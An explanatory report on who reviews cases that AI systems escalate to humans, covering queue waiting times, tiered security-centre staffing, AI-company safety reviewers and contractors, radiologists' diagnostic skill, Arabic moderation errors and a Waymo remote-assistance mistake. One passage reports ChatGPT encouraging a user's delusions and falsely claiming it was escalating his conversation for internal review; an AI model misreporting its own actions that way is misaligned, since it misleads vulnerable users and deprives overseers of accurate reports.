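# Who reviews what AI systems escalate: staffing, routing and expertise in human oversight queues

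## How does a flagged case reach a human reviewer?

AI systems under human oversight usually handle most cases alone and pass the few that are doubtful or dangerous to people. These cases include chat conversations that may point to violence or self-harm, hospital scans that a program has marked as suspicious, security alerts from corporate networks, and driverless cars that have stopped and need help. *Escalation* means passing a case from an automated system to a person who will decide it, or from a junior colleague to a senior one. The *reviewer* is whoever decides the case, whatever their job title. The *oversight queue* is the list of escalated cases waiting for a human decision.

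In a hypothetical case, a man writes in Polish to an AI chat service on a Thursday afternoon about a former supervisor. At first he is only angry, but an hour later he is describing where the supervisor parks and asking how quickly the police could get there.

### The flag, the label and the route

The service's monitoring software flags the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools that do this for ChatGPT, including classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI adds that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a longer pattern. The reviewer of the Polish case will therefore need the whole hour of messages as well as the one that set off the flag.

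OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* names user reports as a second source of cases for the queue, though it is unclear how well reporting works. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form by posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. It published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Someone may still have read the unanswered reports, but the sender has no way to know whether anyone did.

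Most flags are false alarms, even with a very good classifier. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are truly dangerous, and that the classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 99 dangerous conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged case in a hundred is dangerous. The problem is worse in network security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Some operators therefore add a filter that discards probable false alarms before anyone sees them. If the filter discards a dangerous case, no reviewer will see it and correct the mistake.

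The Polish conversation passes the filter. Software gives it a category, "threat of violence", and a priority, which may put it ahead of older cases. In a report on 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, OpenAI describes a classifier that sorts text and images into categories such as harassment, self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and violence. The first label can be wrong, whether software or a person applies it. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions user reports that named one kind of violation where the review found another. The correction came only after someone had read the content, which is too late if the case has already gone to the wrong person because of its label.

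*Routing* means the rules or software that decide which reviewer gets which case. With push routing, the system opens a new case when a reviewer finishes one, choosing it by label, language, age or the reviewers' current load. With pull routing, reviewers look through the waiting cases and take one. Under push routing, cases don't sit waiting because they look tedious or upsetting, but the assignment depends heavily on the label. If the software labels a Polish-language case "violence" but doesn't record the language, the case goes to whoever is free. Under pull routing, a Polish speaker might notice the case and claim it, but reviewers can also choose the cases they prefer and leave the others waiting, which is called *case-picking*.

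A system can combine routing methods. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an OpenAI statement that conversations about plans to harm others go into "specialized pipelines" for a small team. This is push routing to the team, but the quoted phrase doesn't show how the team's members divide the cases.

### The wait

Suppose that flagged cases reach a single reviewer at random moments, 10 an hour on average, and that the reviewer averages 12 an hour, or five minutes each. *Utilisation*, the share of the reviewer's working time that arriving cases take up, is 10 divided by 12, or 83%. The reviewer has ten spare minutes in an average hour. Cases still wait 25 minutes on average, because they arrive in clumps and nobody can store up the idle minutes before a clump to use during it. The formula is:

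mean wait = utilisation ÷ (service rate − arrival rate) = 0.833 ÷ (12 − 10) = 0.417 hours, or 25 minutes

To derive it, let λ be the arrival rate, μ the service rate, and T the mean time from a case's arrival to its decision. By Little's law, the number of undecided cases averages λT in the long run, so a new case has an average of λT cases ahead of it, including the one under review. The reviewer must finish those and then the new case, at an average of 1/μ each. Hence T = (λT + 1)/μ, which rearranges to T = 1/(μ − λ). Here T is 30 minutes, and subtracting the five-minute review leaves a wait of 25 minutes.

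Waiting time climbs steeply as utilisation nears 100%:

| Cases arriving per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 115 minutes |

When 12 or more cases arrive an hour, there is no stable average, and the backlog grows until the rate falls. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group in roughly that position, unable to keep up with the messages it is meant to read.

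Queueing theorists call this model M/M/1, and real oversight queues meet its assumptions only in part. Cases must arrive independently and at a steady average rate, a condition that a surge after a news event would break. Review times must follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, so that the time already spent on a case does not help predict how much remains. The model also requires a single reviewer who never goes off shift and takes cases in order of arrival. Every case must stay in the queue until it is decided, and the queue must have run long enough to reach a steady state.

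If every review took exactly five minutes, the mean wait would halve to 12.5 minutes. It would lengthen if review times varied more than they do in an exponential distribution. Taking cases out of order changes which cases wait longer, but the mean stays the same as long as the order doesn't depend on how long each case will take to review.

The mean also doesn't show how long the slow cases take. In the 10-an-hour queue, about one case in seven takes more than an hour from arrival to decision. An hour is a realistic yardstick because OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets an aim of under one hour for human review. That review precedes every alert from Trusted Contact, a ChatGPT feature that can alert a friend or relative when a user may be at risk of self-harm. A published median could leave out the slow cases in a queue entirely. OpenAI's figures under the Digital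 Services Act give a median of 1 to 30 minutes as "0 Hours", which is how the invented queue's median of 21 minutes would appear.

Some cases have no waiting time to report because nobody ever opens them. Ndichu and colleagues define the "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which no analyst gives any decision. An average waiting time computed from closed cases leaves these cases out.

### Tiers, authority and appeal

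A reviewer in the first tier, or level, now opens the Polish conversation. This tier closes most cases and passes the rest to more experienced reviewers. Security operations centres, which watch an organisation's networks for attacks, have well-defined tiers. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes four. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, sort and prioritise alerts. Tier 2 investigates the complex or severe ones, Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for hidden attackers, and Tier 4 manages the centre.

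OpenAI describes a similar process, in which trained staff assess a flagged conversation in context and then dismiss it, lower its priority, ban the user, or escalate it for more detailed human review. A limited subset of cases is investigated in depth using structured risk criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

The first tier is a weak point in this design. OpenAI describes training those reviewers in its policies and protocols, so a case reaches a specialist only if someone without the specialist's knowledge recognises that it is difficult. In the invented case, the first-tier reviewer reads a machine translation in which one sentence could be a threat or a common Polish idiom. If the reviewer takes it for an idiom, they close the case and the Polish-speaking specialist one tier up never sees it.

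Suppose instead that the reviewer passes the case up to a specialist, who reads the original, takes the sentence for a threat and wants to tell the police. The next step depends on the specialist's *authority*, a reviewer's power to act on a decision without someone else's approval. A reviewer may have authority for some actions but not others. In the statement TechNadu quotes, OpenAI describes the team as "authorized to take action, including banning accounts", but that may not include calling the police.

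In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged descriptions of gun violence by a user who later became the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Some saw the posts as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account, but the activity did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later apologised to the town.

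The published accounts establish that the employees who raised the alarm lacked the power to act on it. Whether they were the better judges is unclear, even though the decision not to contact the police looks like a plain error in hindsight, because the accounts don't show how often employees had urged a police report about users who then harmed nobody.

OpenAI now describes its referral criteria as flexible, to allow for users who never mention a target, a means or a date. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. Without knowing how many cases reviewers considered, we can't tell how cautious the company was.

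In the invented case, the service bans the man, and he appeals. At OpenAI, a person hears such appeals, according to the company's report on 2024. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026, or about one overturned ban for every nine or ten appeals. Anthropic does not separate the bans that a person decided from those that software imposed. Reviewing every ban for five minutes would occupy about 650 people for eight hours a day, weekends included, so software probably imposed most of them.

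EU users of online platforms can also take a dispute to an outside body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, handles social media disputes and disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content (*Transparency Report*, 2026). This figure doesn't show how often first decisions are wrong, because people choose which decisions to contest. Appeals also correct errors in only one direction when the conversation is private. The man can contest his ban, but if the first reviewer had closed the case, the supervisor could not have contested that decision without knowing the conversation existed.

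### What the reviewer needs

A sound decision on the Polish case requires a reviewer who has the expertise, authority and time to make it and who is on shift. Several people can meet these requirements together if they can reach one another quickly.

*Expertise match* means that the reviewer has the knowledge the case needs, which here is Polish and some experience of judging threats. Seniority or years of reviewing spam in English would not supply it. The reviewer also needs authority, because without it a correct judgment may lead to no action.

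Time is the easiest of the four to erode, because waits get shorter when reviewers read less. If the reviewer in the 10-an-hour queue cuts the average review from five minutes to four, utilisation falls to 67% and the mean wait drops from 25 minutes to 8. A manager who watches only the wait would call that a success, but the reviewer may have saved the minute by reading less of the earlier part of the conversation, where the man described the car park.

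*Coverage* is the hours during which a reviewer with a given skill is on duty. If the only Polish speaker leaves at six on Friday evening and returns at nine on Monday morning, a case that arrives just after six waits 63 hours for the right reader, even if the queue's average wait is short. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, relays a San Francisco Standard report about a user of Anthropic's chatbot Claude who threatened the company's chief executive on a Friday afternoon in August 2026. Anthropic told the police at nine the following Tuesday morning. The cause of the delay is unknown, and it could have occurred before any reviewer saw the conversation or during the deliberation afterwards.

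### "Human reviewed"

A statement that a case has gone to a human reviewer may be false. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user emerging from weeks of delusions that the chatbot had encouraged, asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*).

A genuine log entry is better evidence, but it shows only that a person handled the case, not whether that person was competent to decide it. Suppose the service's record of the Polish case reads "human reviewed, 14:40". That would be accurate whether a Polish-speaking specialist with the power to call the police read the whole hour of messages or a first-tier reviewer spent 40 seconds on a machine translation and closed the case.

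## Who staffs the queues now?

The best-documented reviewers work in security operations centres, where researchers have taken jobs as analysts and worked shifts alongside them. Much less is public about the people who read flagged conversations at AI companies. Recent news reports about OpenAI mention hundreds of contractors who read ChatGPT conversations, but they do a different job.

### Safety reviewers at AI companies

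A tiny OpenAI team reads disturbing ChatGPT conversations and has millions of messages to review, according to a Pulitzer Center story. The story opens with Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Reading a million messages at 30 seconds each would take one person more than 8,300 hours, or over four years of full-time work, so a small team can read only what software selects.

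OpenAI also has an Intelligence and Investigations team, and at least two of its members previously studied state-backed activity and online disinformation. According to speaker biographies posted on OpenAI's forum in June (OpenAI, 2026), Albert Zhang looks for misuse of AI by groups in China and was an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. Ben Nimmo, the team's principal investigator, co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and was the first head of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. Two people who speak publicly about threat intelligence are a poor sample of the team, and it is unclear whether the tiny group that reads disturbing chats is part of it.

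Their backgrounds do fit what OpenAI used to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, when ChatGPT began drawing some users into delusions that lasted weeks or months, the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet looking for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and the company didn't see how common the disturbing conversations were. More reviewers would not have helped much, because the company's monitoring wasn't sending them those cases.

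OpenAI now also tries to detect people who are planning violence. Each new kind of harm a company looks for needs its own expertise. Someone who can recognise a Chinese influence campaign from a handful of posts may have no training in judging whether a suicidal user is in immediate danger. A count of safety staff by specialty and language would show gaps in expertise that a single total would hide. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to publish the language part of such a count for their moderators.

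### Contractors who read chats to improve the models

Drawing on leaked internal documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of outside contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, some of them in full. The contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI can improve later ones. Their work includes training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

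This work resembles safety review, because in both jobs a person reads a stranger's private conversation. But the safety reviewer decides what to do about the user, such as whether to ban them or call for help, while the contractor judges the chatbot. They also need different information. Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details before the text reaches them, although it admits that some get through. That protects users' privacy, but it would severely hamper a threat assessment. In the Polish case, a safety reviewer would most need the supervisor's name and the location of the car park.

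Contractors would also see few dangerous conversations if OpenAI picked their chats at random. At the rate assumed earlier, 100 dangerous conversations in every million, a contractor who rated 100 conversations a day would meet one every 100 working days, too seldom to become practised at judging them. Yet 300 such contractors would meet about three a day between them. The automated monitor could have missed those three, so it matters whether contractors can pass worrying chats to the safety team, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's can.

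People hired as reviewers may not do the reading themselves. Some contractors reviewing AI outputs for OpenAI-related projects lost their jobs or their places on the projects after using banned AI tools, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026), which relays an investigation by the news site 404 Media. We can't infer how common the practice is from these cases, since they include only people who were caught. The contractors were also working on model improvement, and there is no evidence here that safety reviewers do the same. But the temptation would be similar in any job that consists of reading long texts quickly, and a "human reviewed" log entry would not show whether the reviewer had used AI.

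OpenAI has used outside labour for this kind of work since ChatGPT's beginnings. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, described outsourced workers in Kenya whose job was to help make the chatbot less toxic. Users seem to know little about these readers. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that they didn't think users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the EU's top court has placed the duty to tell users on the company that collects the data.

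### Levels in a security operations centre

Security operations centres describe their reviewers in more detail, usually by level. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, define three levels for an economic model of such centres:

| Level | Work | Typical experience |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Follows documented procedures | 0–2 years |
| L2 | Uses analytical judgment and connects evidence from several systems | 3–5 years |
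| L3 | Does deep technical analysis in a specialist field | 6 years or more |

The levels are a convention that Casoria and colleagues found in job descriptions, vendors' documents and practitioners' writing. No formal standard prescribes them, and the four-tier scheme described earlier is equally legitimate. "A Level 2 analyst reviewed it" may therefore mean different things at different companies. The rules for moving a case up a level also vary, because NIST, the US standards body whose incident-handling guide many centres follow, sets no thresholds for escalation.

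Casoria and colleagues borrow a distinction from ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services. Functional escalation sends a case to someone with the right skills or knowledge of the system, while hierarchical escalation sends it to someone with more seniority or authority. A tiered system combines the two, since each higher level is supposed to have both more expertise and more authority. This works when the senior analyst knows the system. But if only a second-year analyst understands an old payroll server, moving a case about it up a level takes it away from the person who could solve it.

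Many centres have trouble filling the upper levels. Casoria and colleagues cite surveys in which 67% of organisations report a shortage of cybersecurity staff and 90% report skills gaps. They also cite a finding that 70% of analysts with under five years' experience leave within three years. If that rate held for new recruits, only three in ten would still be at the centre when they reached the experience expected of L2. Those who leave may use their general skills at another employer, but the centre loses what they learned about its network.

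### How many analysts does a centre need?

The same economic model includes a formula for the working time a centre needs at each level. For each severity of alert, multiply four numbers:

analyst hours at a level = alerts × share that need a person × hours per alert × that level's share of the work

The total is then the sum of the results for all severities. Suppose a centre receives 900 low-severity and 100 high-severity alerts a day. Software handles 70% of the low-severity alerts without help. The rest take ten minutes each, with L1 doing 90% of the work and L2 the other 10%. Every high-severity alert needs a person and takes an hour of work, of which L1 does 20%, L2 50% and L3 30%.

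| Level | Hours on low severity | Hours on high severity | Total hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 40.5 | 20 | 60.5 |
| L2 | 4.5 | 50 | 54.5 |
| L3 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

High-severity alerts are a tenth of the arrivals here but take up 69% of the hours. If each analyst can spend seven hours of a shift on alerts, the centre needs at least nine people at L1, eight at L2 and five at L3 every day. Even that is tight, because nine L1 analysts would be at 96% utilisation.

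In the invented figures, automating every low-severity alert would save the centre 45 of its 145 analyst hours. It would still need all 30 hours from L3 and 50 of the 54.5 from L2, and analysts at those two levels are the hardest to hire.

### A centre staffed largely by students

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 14 months that two doctoral students spent as Tier 1 analysts in the security operations centre of a large university. They trained on its tools and procedures, took regular shifts and kept field notes, a method called participant observation. At any one time the centre had 10 to 20 student analysts, two full-time analysts and two managers. The student analysts worked 10 to 20 hours a week and stayed for one to two years.

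These numbers give between 100 and 400 student hours a week. If the two full-time analysts worked 40 hours each, the students supplied between 56% and 83% of all analyst time. The total of 180 to 480 hours, spread evenly over day and night, would put between one and three analysts on duty at any moment, far fewer than readers might expect from a headcount of "up to 22 analysts".

Turnover is high by design because the centre is also meant to teach. The 15 students stay for 18 months on average, so ten leave every year and the permanent staff must train a replacement almost every month. The students leave at about the time they would move past L1 in Casoria and colleagues' scheme of experience levels.

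The students can still be good reviewers. The university had many applicants for each job, and most tickets are harmless. Triage also depends on knowing the university's systems, users and recurring alerts, and a student who has worked there for a year may know these better than an experienced outsider. The rare ticket that only looks routine is a harder problem, because a student has to spot it first and two full-time analysts can't be there for every shift.

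### AI takes over part of the first tier's work

The researchers found that Tier 1 analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small part of it deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion. They therefore built an AI agent to gather the information. Given a ticket, the agent checks whether outside services know the suspicious address to be malicious, searches the centre's logs for the internal computer that contacted it, identifies that device and traces it to a person. It then drafts a report in the format analysts already used. The agent can look things up but cannot change anything in the centre's systems, and an analyst still decides whether to close the ticket.

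Managers chose a group of experienced analysts, who could use the agent on real tickets during the last four months. Analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of the time per ticket. This estimate is rough because it compares measured times with the analysts' recollection of how long the manual work took. The reuse rate measures only how often analysts accepted the drafts, and they would also have accepted a wrong draft that looked convincing. Banstola and colleagues attribute the high reuse rate largely to how easy the evidence was to check. Later versions included screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted, so analysts could compare the draft with its source.

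Other studies suggest the same division of labour. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to language models over ten months, or about seven queries per analyst a month. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data and polishing their writing, and they made the decisions themselves. Banstola and colleagues also cite a study by Kramer and colleagues in which 18 analysts worked with 50 real incidents. AI-only summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors, while summaries that people and AI wrote together saved effort and were more consistent. Such omissions matter most in escalation, because the next reviewer may read only the summary.

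The financial incentive, however, is to remove the person. Casoria and colleagues simulated the costs and savings of language models in security operations centres and found most set-ups unprofitable. With a person checking the output, the most accurate models could justify an upfront investment of about 10% of the centre's usual operating costs. Full autonomy raised that to 80–90%, while eliminating the cost of redoing the AI's failed tasks raised it only to 20%. But Casoria and colleagues assumed that the finished work is as good as a human analyst's, and if nobody checks it, a centre may not find out when that assumption is wrong.

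Automating the first tier could also cause a shortage in the higher tiers several years later. L2 analysts need three to five years' experience, much of which they now get from L1 work. A centre that stops hiring beginners will have to train its future specialists some other way or compete for other centres' analysts. The kind of assistance the university tried threatens on-the-job training less, provided the students still check the evidence themselves.

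### What is known about each group

| Group | Number | Who they are | Hours and training | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's readers of disturbing chats | A "tiny group" (Pulitzer Center) | Trained staff, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases (OpenAI) | Training in OpenAI's policies and protocols | Exact number, locations, languages and shifts |
| OpenAI's investigators | Two named members | Former researchers of influence operations and security threats (OpenAI) | Professional experience before joining | Size of the team and its link to the readers of disturbing chats |
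| OpenAI's Project Lily | Hundreds (Cox) | Outside contractors who rate replies; not safety reviewers | Unclear | Locations, hours, and any route for passing on a dangerous chat |
| Anthropic's reviewers | Unclear | People review chats to improve models (Cox); a separate safety process handles threats | Unclear | Numbers, employers, locations and languages for both kinds of work |
| One university's security operations centre | 10–20 students, two full-time analysts, two managers (Banstola and colleagues) | Mostly the university's own students | 10–20 hours a week for one to two years; training on the centre's tools and procedures | How often the analysts' decisions are right |
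| Security operations centres in general | Varies | L1 to L3 analysts (Casoria and colleagues) | From 0–2 years' experience at L1 to six or more at L3 | What a given level means at a given centre, since no standard defines it |

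## How much does the reviewer's skill change the decision?

Reviewers' records are hard to compare because reviewers get different cases. A specialist who misses 5% of dangerous conversations may be a better judge than a beginner who misses 2%, if the specialist sees only the conversations that beginners found difficult. If cases are assigned at random, each reviewer gets a similar mix over thousands of cases, so lasting differences between their decisions must come from the reviewers.

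In hospital emergency departments, a chest X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call when it needs reading, so assignment is close to random. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) uses this to study how 3,199 radiologists in the US Veterans Health Administration diagnosed pneumonia, covering about 4.7 million X-rays from 1999 to 2015. AI played no part, but the task resembles a reviewer's because the radiologist looks at an ambiguous case and decides whether to flag a problem.

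### Skill and threshold

Two reviewers may disagree about the same case because one judges it better or because one wants more evidence before acting. *Skill* is how accurately a reviewer can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. The *threshold* is how dangerous a case has to look before the reviewer raises the alarm.

Suppose that Anna and Ben both review the same 1,000 flagged conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. They are equally skilled and sort the conversations into the same five piles, but they draw the line in different places:

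| Pile | Conversations | Dangerous | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 50 | 40 | Escalates | Escalates |
| Worrying | 100 | 30 | Escalates | Escalates |
| Doubtful | 150 | 20 | Closes | Escalates |
| Probably harmless | 300 | 8 | Closes | Closes |
| Harmless | 400 | 2 | Closes | Closes |

Anna catches 70 dangerous conversations and raises 80 false alarms. Ben catches 90 and raises 210 false alarms. They differ only in how they treat doubtful conversations, which makes Ben look safer and Anna look more efficient. Either could match the other's results right away by treating those conversations the same way.

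Whether the doubtful pile should go up depends on how bad each kind of error is. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a rule for security alerts that works here too:

escalate if the probability of danger is at least: cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. In the doubtful pile, 13% of cases are dangerous, so Ben is right to escalate them. If a miss is only five times as bad, the threshold rises to about 17% and Anna is right. A manager can settle their disagreement by deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and telling them both.

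Carla also escalates 300 conversations, but she catches only 65 of the dangerous ones. She escalates twice as many conversations as Anna and still misses more dangerous ones, 35 against Anna's 30. Carla must be worse at telling dangerous conversations from the rest, and a new instruction about costs won't fix that. If she differed from Anna only in having a lower threshold, she would escalate everything Anna does and some more, so she would miss at most 30.

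### Radiologists who raised more alarms also missed more

Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient left the emergency department without a pneumonia diagnosis and then received one within ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds, like Anna and Ben, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed it less often.

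A patient's chance of being diagnosed with pneumonia was 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates and 12.3% with one at the 90th. The chance of going home with undiagnosed pneumonia was 0.2% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates and 1.8% with one at the 90th. Among radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia equally often, the miss rate was still 0.7 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile than at the 10th.

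To measure how much of this came from skill, Chan and colleagues built a model. Every patient has a hidden degree of illness, and anyone above a cut-off c has pneumonia. The radiologist sees only a blurred version of the truth. Skill, written α, is the correlation between what the radiologist sees and how ill the patient is, so a radiologist with α = 1 sees perfectly. Each radiologist also has a cost ratio β, the number of false alarms that they consider as bad as one miss. The model assumes that radiologists know their own skill and choose the threshold that minimises the total cost of their errors:

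threshold = (c − z√(1 − α²)) ÷ α

Here z is the point on a standard normal curve with a share β/(1 + β) of the area to its left. A radiologist who worries more about misses has a higher β and so a higher z, which lowers the threshold.

The estimates put average skill at 0.85, with 0.76 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treats a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. About 5.1% of patients have pneumonia, which makes c about 1.64. Putting these numbers into the model shows roughly what the gap in skill means for 1,000 patients, 51 of them with pneumonia, if both radiologists use the average cost ratio:

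| | Less skilled (α = 0.76) | More skilled (α = 0.93) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Patients diagnosed | 118 | 95 |
| Pneumonia caught | 36 | 46 |
| False alarms | 82 | 49 |
| Pneumonia missed | 15 | 5 |

The less skilled radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in more patients because they can rule it out in fewer, and treating a healthy patient seems better than sending a sick one home. The low threshold is sensible given what they can see. If the hospital told them to diagnose as few patients as their more skilled colleague, they would miss even more cases.

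Chan and colleagues then simulated what would happen if every radiologist had average skill. Variation fell by 39% in diagnosis rates and by 78% in miss rates. Having every radiologist weigh missed cases against false alarms in the same way instead reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates.

In the simulations, imposing a single threshold on all radiologists made results worse than letting them choose their own, so managers who make reviewers more consistent may also make their decisions worse. Tailoring the threshold to each radiologist's skill helped only a little. Combining the judgments of two radiologists closed 35% of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis. That figure is an upper bound because it assumes the two make independent mistakes, whereas the same shadow on an X-ray may mislead both.

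### How solid are these numbers?

The assignment was only nearly random, so the researchers checked 77 characteristics of the patients and the X-ray orders. These strongly predicted whether a patient would get a diagnosis but barely predicted which radiologist would read the image. At 44 of the 104 hospital stations, patients' ages did not differ significantly between radiologists. The link between diagnoses and misses was stronger at these stations, whereas it should have been weaker if some radiologists had missed more pneumonia only because they received sicker patients.

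Misses are harder to count. A patient with untreated pneumonia might go to a hospital outside the Veterans system, or a second doctor might overlook it too. The main results held when Chan and colleagues included only patients who used the system heavily, and when they counted only pneumonia serious enough for a hospital admission. Their model also has to allow for patients who developed pneumonia after the first visit. About a third of the X-rays were probably for other problems, such as a broken rib, where even a poor radiologist would be unlikely to diagnose pneumonia.

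The 39% and 78% figures depend on these adjustments and on the model's assumption of normal distributions. The finding that radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more does not depend on that assumption, so it is more robust.

"Skill" in this study also includes effort, help from colleagues, and how clearly the radiologist reports to the treating doctor, who shares in the diagnosis. All the radiologists had trained for years to read such images. Reviewers in a queue that mixes languages and kinds of harm might differ more in skill, but the X-ray data don't measure how much more. An AI company could also audit its own reviewers by assigning cases at random, though it would find misses harder to count.

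### Arabic posts and the wrong dialect

A reviewer can be skilled at one kind of case and nearly useless at another. In content moderation, the clearest example is a reviewer who doesn't fully understand the language of the content under review.

Meta commissioned BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, to review its moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. BSR interviewed staff and examined internal data. Its report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (September 2022), found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, relative to the number of speakers in the region.

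BSR listed dialect as one possible cause. Spoken Arabic varies greatly between regions, and posts "may not have been routed" to reviewers who understood the dialect. BSR did not establish that this happened. It asked Meta to investigate and gave no count of misrouted posts. It also suspected that Meta's Arabic classifiers made more mistakes on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects.

These two suspected causes could reinforce each other. Meta trains its classifiers on reviewers' past decisions, so BSR thought the classifiers probably reproduced the errors of reviewers who lacked the language skills or cultural knowledge. A reviewer who misreads a common Palestinian phrase as a threat may therefore help train the classifiers to flag it. More posts with the phrase would then reach the queue already labelled as threats, and reviewers might make the same mistake again.

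Changing the threshold would be a poor remedy. BSR found that Meta had also failed to remove some Arabic posts that broke its rules, including incitement to violence against Israelis. If reviewers who don't understand a dialect remove fewer posts, they spare more innocent ones but leave up more incitement, and the reverse happens if they remove more. Reducing both errors requires someone who can read the post. But finding both errors doesn't prove that the reviewers didn't understand the dialect, since any imperfect reviewer makes some of each.

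The missing knowledge is easier to see in the case of a worker at an outsourcing company who added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a list of blocked terms. The worker was updating the list from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Many users had been posting the hashtag about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered that month. The block hid the hashtag from search results. Unlike the OpenAI employees in the Tumbler Ridge case, this worker had the authority to act but apparently didn't know what the term meant.

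Meta (2022) replied that it was already exploring how to send Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect, and it marked the recommendation "assessing feasibility". It was considering hiring reviewers with a wider range of dialects and had begun experimenting with a classifier to identify dialects. It had also changed the process for blocked terms so that internal experts assess suggestions from outsourcing companies. Meta added that publishing the reply did not mean it accepted BSR's findings.

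Dialect routing began in November 2024, three and a half years after the violence. Meta (2025) describes a system that detects a post's dialect and sends the post to the moderators most likely to understand it. The company had concluded from an internal assessment that such routing would make its moderation of the most serious Arabic content more precise, so it seems to believe that the mismatch caused errors. In its final update, Meta says it expects fewer errors but gives no error rates from before or after the change, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

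### A wrong answer about a school bus

Other mistakes can be avoided without rare expertise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

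The software had correctly brought the car to a safe stop and was right to ask for help. The remote assistant had the authority the case needed but gave the wrong answer, which led the car to commit a traffic violation. Engineers define remote assistance as giving the vehicle information or advice, and here the advice was enough to set the car moving.

The NTSB gives no reason for the error and is still investigating the probable cause. The assistant might have had a poor view of the bus, misunderstood "active signals" or answered too quickly. These problems need different remedies, such as better video, a clearer question or more time, so it is too early to blame the assistant's training. Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. They may have seen the signals and ignored them, so their behaviour doesn't show that the signals were hard to see.

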